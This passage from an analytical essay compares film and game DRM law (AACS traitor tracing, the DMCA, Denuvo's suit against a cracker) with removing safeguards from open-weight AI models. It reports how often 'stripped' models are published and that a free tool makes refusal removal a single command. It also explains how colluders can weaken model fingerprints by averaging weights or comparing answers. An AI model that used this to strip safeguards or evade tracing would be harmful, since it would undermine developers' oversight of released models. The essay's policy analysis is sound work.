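If pirates share a decrypted film, the authority can't tell from a leaked key which player they used. AACS therefore includes *traitor tracing*, a way to find out whose copy leaked. Princeton CITP describes how a disc can contain eight slightly different versions of a few short snippets of the film, encrypted so that each player can decrypt only one version of each. The combination in a pirated copy points to the player that made it. If there are N players, the number that match all s snippets is about

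$$\frac{N}{8^{s}}$$

For 100 million players, nine snippets are enough, because 8⁹ is about 134 million.

Pirates can get around this by *collusion*, combining different copies to hide where they came from. Two pirates might take some snippets from one player and some from the other, so that the combined film matches neither player and may even match a third person's. Using more snippets helps trace the pirates, because they can only use versions they have.

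Suppose a studio marks 80 snippets of a film, and two pirates make a copy by choosing at random between their versions of each snippet. Each pirate's player then matches the copy on about 45 snippets (half of them, plus some by chance). An innocent player matches about 10, and even the closest of 100 million innocent players matches only about 30. Larger groups are harder to catch because, even with the best codes, which Gábor Tardos described in 2003, the number of marks needed grows with the square of the number of pirates. Catching ten pirates takes about 25 times as many marks as catching two.

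The studios were slow to use the feature. In *Hybrid Traitor Tracing*, Jin and Lotspiech described the system they had worked on as, to their knowledge, the first large-scale deployment of traitor tracing, but in early 2007 Princeton CITP had not yet found a disc that used it. A later analysis, *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*, calculated that the AACS method could revoke only 85 keys with the settings its designers had reported.

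### How many stripped models circulate

People already share methods and tools for removing safeguards from open-weight models, along with the results. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Together these are less than half a percent of the 2.67 million public models that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on Hugging Face at the end of February, but anyone who wants one can find it by searching the site.

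Until late 2025, producing a stripped model took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Output rose from about 89 new stripped models a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounted for a little over half of the new models, but the rest came to about 150 a month, also above the earlier rate, so output was probably growing for other reasons too.

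How many people use these models may depend more on convenience than on supply. 10a Labs also counted new programs on GitHub that run on stripped models. The count rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the tool appeared, as an easy way of installing such models matured. The researchers classified a quarter of the 1,643 programs as explicitly malicious. They used an AI model to sort their search results and didn't check its accuracy, so all these counts are approximate.

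10a Labs gives no download figures. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. That total overstates the demand for stripped models, because the most popular entry, with 20 million downloads, is a model that the company Mistral itself published. Fewer than 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the typical model had far fewer than the average. Hugging Face's public counts are also less precise than the internal counts used in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which exclude duplicates. For comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026.

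Most first-break costs are small when divided among even 10,000 users. The 200-dollar attack on filtered models comes to two cents per user. A safeguard that cost 741,000 dollars to remove, the most demanding target in the forum post's calculation, would come to 74 dollars per user, although someone would have to pay the full amount up front.

The supply is easier to disrupt than you would expect from these numbers. Biddle and colleagues observed that a tiny fraction of users provided most of the files on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, and thought this made the network vulnerable. On Hugging Face, three accounts produced 52 percent of the repackaged models. One of these accounts, with 936 models, has since disappeared from the site, though 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain available elsewhere.

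### A different copy for each downloader

A developer could give Anna and Ben slightly different weights, but they could still share a method or a tool. Fine-tuning finds the right changes for whatever weights it starts from. The one-command tool works on models that differ far more than two copies of one model would, since 10a Labs found that a single user had applied it to 72 model families in 79 days. Anna could also share her stripped model, which would run just as well on Ben's computer.

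Making each copy different could interfere with one kind of sharing. Anna can publish a small file of changes for Ben to add to his own copy, instead of a whole model. If the developer shuffled some of the units differently in each copy, without changing its answers, Anna's changes would land in the wrong places in Ben's. She could then upload the whole model instead, which takes longer but works for everyone.

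Making each copy different is more useful for tracing leaks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give unusual but sensible answers to 24,576 secret questions, without much loss of ability. When they used 8,192 question-and-answer pairs, over 60 percent survived ordinary fine-tuning. If every recipient's copy had different pairs, the developer could question a leaked model to find out whose copy it was, even with access only through somebody's website.

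Three recipients could collude by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore assigned each pair to each copy at random, in one test with a probability of 24.3 percent. With 2,048 pairs, the number that all three colluders' copies have in common is about

$$2{,}048 \times 0.243^3 \approx 29$$

The colluders' copies agree on these 29 answers, so the colluders give them. An innocent recipient's copy contains only about 7 of the 29. Nasery and colleagues expect large groups of colluders to be rare, because running five copies costs five times as much as running one.

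But colluders can also average the weights of their copies into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than the original. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that averaging two marked image classifiers preserved their accuracy but destroyed much of the identifying information. They developed marks that withstand averaging better, but tested them on image classifiers, not chat models.

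Tracing suits a developer that knows its recipients and has forbidden them to pass the model on. *ZK-Trace* (2026) describes a system for enrolled recipients, and even there the mark can't show whether a copy leaked from the recipient or from the developer's own server. In an open release, Anna could download ten copies under ten names and average them to weaken the marks. If she didn't, the mark would lead to an account that she may have opened under a false name. A test that wrongly matched one copy in a million would also produce about three innocent suspects for every leak of a model with three million copies.

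Open release also relies on people passing models on. Everyone who used a compressed copy from the same third party would have the same mark. If one of them stripped the safeguard and published the result, the mark would lead to the person who compressed the model. Ben could no longer check his download against a single published hash, and two researchers studying the same model would have slightly different weights.

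A developer could avoid these problems by registering recipients and forbidding redistribution. For example, it might release a model to fifty hospitals under contract. A hospital that knew its copy was marked would probably guard it more carefully, and if the copy leaked anyway, the developer could refuse to give that hospital the next model.

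## Laws against circumvention

An *anti-circumvention law* forbids anyone to defeat a technical protection measure or to supply the tools to do so. Copyright owners have had this remedy since the late 1990s. It is broader than a contract, which binds only the parties to it. A contract that licenses a model to fifty hospitals, for example, does not bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy online. With an anti-circumvention law, a film studio can sue someone who breaks a disc's encryption even if that person never copies the film.

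### The treaty, the DMCA and the European directive

Most of these laws go back to the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which countries negotiated in 1996 at the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Article 11 requires member countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of effective technological measures. This requirement covers only measures that authors use to exercise their copyrights and that block acts that neither the author nor the law allows. If a country lets libraries copy films for preservation, the treaty doesn't require it to punish a librarian who breaks a film's encryption to make such a copy.

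The United States went further in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The section treats measures that control access to a work, such as a password, differently from measures that only prevent copying:

| What a person does | The measure controls access | The measure only prevents copying |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past it himself | Forbidden | Allowed, though the copying may be illegal |
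| Supplies a tool for getting past it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A general-purpose program for studying software meets none of these conditions, so it is legal even though crackers use such programs every day.

Some exemptions are permanent, including limited ones for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, can add temporary exemptions, which cover only the act of circumvention. A farmer may therefore bypass the software lock on his tractor to repair it, but nobody may sell him a program designed for that purpose.

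In the European Union, Article 6 of a 2001 copyright directive forbids both circumvention and the tools for it. Circumvention is illegal only if the person knows, or has good reason to know, that they are doing it. Governments must make sure that people entitled to certain copyright exceptions can still use them. Ordinary software comes under a separate, narrower rule about tools. But in a 2014 case about Nintendo consoles, the EU's highest court decided that the 2001 directive can apply to video games because they also contain pictures and sound.

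### Why a breakable lock counts as "effective"

Under section 1201, a measure "effectively controls access to a work" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to use information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get at the work. DVD encryption qualifies because a player needs a key. The definition does not require the measure to be hard to defeat.

The film studios tested the law in 2000, when they sued the hacker magazine *2600* and its publisher, Eric Corley, for posting the DVD-copying program DeCSS. The defendants argued that the DVD encryption was too weak to be effective. Judge Lewis Kaplan replied that, on their reading, the law would cover only protection measures that nobody could break, which don't need legal protection. He ordered them to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

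An appeals court upheld the order in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. By then the dispute was mainly about free speech. The judges agreed that computer code is speech, but held that the government could restrict DeCSS because of what the program does when run. They also rejected the argument that people needed DeCSS to make lawful use of short extracts. They noted that a critic could film the screen, and that the law didn't guarantee the best technical quality.

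The European definition is slightly more favourable to defendants, because it requires a measure to achieve its "protection objective". In 2007 a Helsinki court acquitted two men over a program for decrypting DVDs, ruling that free tools had made the encryption ineffective. An appeals court reversed the acquittals the following year.

### Printer cartridges and garage doors

Courts have been stricter about what counts as controlling access. Lexmark, a printer manufacturer, sold toner cartridges with a chip that the printer checked before running its software. Static Control sold a substitute chip to firms that refilled the cartridges. In 2004 an appeals court ruled that Lexmark was unlikely to win under section 1201, because the chip controlled only whether the software ran, and anyone who owned the printer could read the software straight from its memory.

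In the same year, another appeals court rejected a claim by Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers, against a rival that sold compatible remote controls. The court held that section 1201 covers only circumvention with a reasonable connection to copyright infringement, and homeowners do not infringe copyright by opening their own garages.

The appeals court that covers California disagreed on that point in 2010, in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. It ruled that getting past an access control can be illegal even if no infringement follows. But like the judges in the Lexmark case, it found that the game's monitoring software didn't control access to the code on players' own disks, only to the live game on the company's servers.

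### Denuvo sues voices38

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in northern California, where the 2010 ruling applies. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the company accused voices38 of defeating its protection in 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. But the DMCA lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue, and Denuvo argued that cracks damage its business of selling protection.

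Denuvo's lawyers followed the statute closely. According to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*, they described the product as measures that "effectively control access to copyrighted works" and accused voices38 of publishing ways to get around them. They asked for damages and an order covering past, present and future games. In Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo sues anonymous game cracker 'voices38' over alleged DRM circumvention*, Khullar notes that no court has yet tested the allegations.

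Denuvo had to identify the defendant before the case could go further. It knew of a Reddit account, a Discord account and seven accounts on the game shop Steam that it believed were connected to the cracks. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* that Denuvo first asked the three companies for help. Discord didn't answer, and Reddit and Valve, which owns Steam, wanted a legal order. Denuvo then asked the court for subpoenas, which are orders to hand over information. PlayGround.ru's *Суд потребовал от Denuvo сузить запросы на раскрытие личности Voices38* reports that Judge Haywood Gilliam told Denuvo to narrow its requests because they sought too much personal data. He allowed the subpoenas on 16 October.

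The answers, which Denuvo summarised for the court in November, gave it neither a name nor an address. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes them:

- Discord sent one page about a deleted account. The fields for e-mail address, phone number and IP address (which can help locate a computer) all read "Not found".
- Valve sent records for all seven Steam accounts. They had seven different e-mail addresses and various billing names, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.
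- Reddit sent nothing and made eleven objections, partly on free-speech grounds.

Reddit had won on similar grounds before. Gizmodo's *Judge Says Reddit Doesn't Have to NARC on Users Who Discussed Torrenting* describes a 2023 case in which film producers suing an internet provider wanted to identify Reddit users who had discussed piracy. The judge refused because the producers hadn't shown a need that outweighed the users' right to speak anonymously. Reddit's position may be weaker this time, because Denuvo wants to identify the person it is suing rather than people who might have useful evidence.

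One Steam account was created on the same day as the Discord account, and most of its logins came from Germany. On the day the judge allowed the subpoenas, somebody changed its player name to "[deleted]". Denuvo took this as a sign that voices38 knew about the case. But voices38 has denied owning any of the seven accounts, according to IT之家 (2026), and no public evidence proves otherwise. Denuvo has asked for another 90 days, until 15 March 2027, to find and notify the defendant. It wants to follow leads from e-mail and internet providers, a private file-sharing site, and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes with each crack. Each step would need further permission from the court or legal proceedings abroad.

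### What the lawsuit changed

The clearest sign of a wider effect came on 27 September, when reports spread that DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, had disbanded. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, credits the group with more than 60 games and mentions a message in which a member confirmed that it had disbanded. It is less certain that the lawsuit was the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* relies on a source in the piracy scene who thought the lawsuit was "probably" the reason, and Van der Sar notes that a member reportedly called it a concern. The timing makes this explanation likely, but Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, was also preparing a technical countermeasure, and the group may have had other reasons.

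The forum CS.Rin, where the group's bypasses often first appeared, removed the links to them and banned some of its members. Tom's Hardware suggests that the forum wanted to reduce its legal exposure, even though it is hosted in Russia, but this too is an inference. One forum user thought that every release included the bypass code, so others could continue the work fairly easily.

The lawsuit's effect on voices38, if any, was temporary. After news of the suit, voices38 wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal". No new cracks had appeared by the time Van der Sar reported on the subpoena request in October, and he said the reason was unknown. voices38 resumed later that month with a crack of *Atomfall*. In November voices38 announced the crack of *Phantom Blade Zero* from a new Reddit account, because somebody had deleted the original account after Denuvo sued. By the end of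 November, Denuvo had obtained some account records but had not stopped voices38.

The lawsuit could be useful to Denuvo even if voices38 never appears in court. Van der Sar points out that a default judgment would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed, and might frighten other crackers by confirming that Denuvo can sue them directly.

### Voksi and other people with names

Denuvo had more success in 2018 against a Bulgarian cracker called Voksi, whom the police could find. PC Gamer's *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies* quotes Irdeto as saying that Bulgaria's cybercrime unit arrested him after the company's investigation. Voksi disputed that he was arrested and said he had gone to the police voluntarily to make a statement. The police took his server and personal computer, and his website went offline. He offered Denuvo a peaceful settlement,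 but the company told him the decision was up to the prosecutor.

This disrupted one cracker's work, but its effect on cracking in general is hard to isolate. Denuvo also strengthened its protection in 2018, which could explain why its games took longer to crack for a while.

Nintendo has also done better against people it could identify. GamesIndustry.biz's *Nintendo subpoenas Google, Discord, Reddit and more in ongoing Switch pirate crackdown* reports that Nintendo won a default judgment against James Williams, whom it accused of running shops for pirated games, after he failed to appear in court. In the same year, the makers of Ryujinx, a program that runs Nintendo games on other machines, shut it down at Nintendo's request. A company can get results like these without a trial, but only if it can identify the people involved.

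### The critics' case

Critics of anti-circumvention law argue that it has hindered people who find flaws in protections. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that presenting a paper on its music watermarks could expose his team to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference four months after the withdrawal. In the summer of 2001, US agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov over software he had written for his employer. He had spoken at a conference about weaknesses in Adobe's e-books. He spent about three weeks in jail, and a jury later acquitted his employer.

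Wider exemptions for security research have since reduced this risk, but researchers still have to work out whether they qualify. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the problem, because a researcher who drops a project after talking to a lawyer leaves no court record.

Owners who want to repair what they have bought face a similar obstacle. Manufacturers can lock the software in tractors, medical equipment or kitchen machines, so that a repair involves getting past an access control. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress added an exemption for repairing commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants. But without a legal supply of tools, an exemption mainly helps people who can make their own. Owners of games whose activation servers have closed have the same problem.

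The critics can also point out that piracy continued. By the spring of 2026, 28 years after Congress passed the DMCA, crackers had defeated or bypassed Denuvo in nearly every PC game known to use it. This is good evidence that the law can't stop skilled anonymous people, but we can't infer from it how many more people would have done the same work openly, or sold it, if it had been legal.

Laws against circumvention have affected companies that sell openly. 321 Studios sold software for copying DVDs in American shops until courts ordered it to stop in 2004. It closed that year, but free programs that did the same job remained online. SlySoft, whose program defeated the updated protection on Blu-ray discs, closed in 2016 after legal trouble in Antigua, but its developers soon continued under another name.

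### Would removing a model's safeguard be circumvention?

If a developer sued Anna under section 1201 for training the refusals out of her copy, it would first have to show that copyright protects the model's weights. American copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic calculation sets the weights. The developer could argue that copyright protects compiled programs, which a computer also generates. But a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights in any form. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights.

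Even if the weights are copyrighted, the safeguard doesn't seem to control access to them. Anna can read every number in the file before she removes the safeguard, just as the printer owner in the Lexmark case could read the software whether or not the toner chip was authenticated. The developer might argue that the safeguard controls access to the answers the model refuses to give, as the monitoring software controlled access to the live game. But the live game was Blizzard's own copyrighted work, while a toxin recipe generated by a model probably has no copyright owner, since the US Copyright Office and the courts require a human author.

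The developer would also have to show that Anna acted without the copyright owner's permission. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model, including by removing refusals, and distribute the result. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, by contrast, forbids people to circumvent or remove its safety measures. Meta could treat a violation as a breach of the licence. But if the weights aren't copyrighted, its claim depends on contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to its terms.

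The law fits encrypted weights much better, because the encryption would control access to them just as a DVD's encryption controls access to the film. If Anna extracted the key from an enclave on her computer, she could be breaking the law, provided the weights were copyrighted.

In the 2024 round of exemptions to section 1201, researchers proposed one for testing generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused it on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms of service and their power to suspend accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change. The refusal therefore did not establish that removing a safeguard is illegal. The dispute was also mainly about hosted systems, and a company can't stop someone from using a downloaded model by suspending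 their account.

### Laws written for altered models

A legislature could ban the removal of safeguards directly, without relying on copyright. No major jurisdiction appears to have a general ban of this kind, but some have passed or proposed narrower rules:

| Law or proposal | What it forbids or requires |
|---|---|
| China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025 | Nobody may maliciously remove the labels on AI-generated content, or provide tools or services for doing so |
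| California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, as amended in 2025 | Large providers of image, video and audio generators must revoke the licence of a customer who removes the system's ability to mark its output |
| A British bill introduced in February 2025 | Nobody may make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse |

The Chinese rules are closest to the DMCA because they cover both circumvention and the tools for it, but they protect the labels on a model's output, not the model's refusals. Duties like the Californian one fit open licences badly, because a provider that has given everyone irrevocable permission to use its model cannot revoke that permission.

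The British approach avoids the question of what counts as removing a safeguard. A prosecutor would have to show what the tool was made or adapted for, whether its maker had altered an existing model or trained one from scratch. This works for a narrow category of material that is illegal to possess anyway. It would be harder to extend to biology or hacking, where a model adapted for a hospital or a security firm might have many of the same capabilities as one adapted for a criminal.

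A general ban would also need to allow for accidents and research. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a small company that adapted a chat model for its customers might break the law without knowing it. A requirement of intent, like the one in the European rule on circumvention, would protect the company. Researchers who test safeguards remove them on purpose, so they would need an exemption that also covered the tools they share. Otherwise, like the farmer, they could be allowed to remove safeguards but unable to get the tools to do it. The law could not ban fine-tuning software, because almost all of its uses are lawful, but it could more easily ban a program advertised as removing refusals with one command.

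### Publishing a stripped model and keeping one

A ban might be most effective against people who publish stripped models under a stable name. Three Hugging Face accounts produced about half of the repackaged models that 10a Labs counted, and a court or the site could close those accounts. Companies that host files usually comply with legal demands. Rouse's *AI-Driven Decompilation Risk Triggers GTA Style Criminal Race For GTA 6!* (2026) reports that the publisher Take-Two had more than 3,000 code repositories removed from GitHub after people began using AI tools to build unofficial PC versions of the game. Take-Two could demand this because it owns the game's copyright. A developer whose licence allows people to share modified versions would need a new law to make the same demand.

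Takedowns would mainly hinder casual users, and some publishers would move to sites abroad. Rouse notes that anti-circumvention laws are weak or narrow in some countries. Denuvo hires lawyers because cracks threaten its income, but a developer that gives its model away may lose little when someone removes the safeguards, so a public authority would probably have to carry out and pay for enforcement.

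Anna is harder to deter if she fine-tunes her copy at home and never shares it. The penalty she can expect is

$$p \times F$$

where p is the probability that somebody catches her and F is the penalty if they do. In a civil case under section 1201, a court can award up to 2,500 dollars for each act of circumvention without proof of the actual loss. If a similar law covered safeguards and one private tamperer in 10,000 were caught, the expected penalty would be 25 cents. For someone who published the model under a traceable name and had one chance in five of getting caught, it would be 500 dollars.

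Raising F might deter a hobbyist, but it would add little for someone already planning a murder and risking life in prison. A ban could still help police stop that person. If they found a stripped model and a shopping list while investigating something else, they could make an arrest before the attack, without having to prove exactly what the suspect intended. Laws against possessing explosives without a licence work this way. But explosives have few innocent uses in a private home, whereas thousands of people have downloaded uncensored models to write fiction or just to avoid refusals. A possession offence would cover these people too unless Parliament or Congress wrote it very narrowly.
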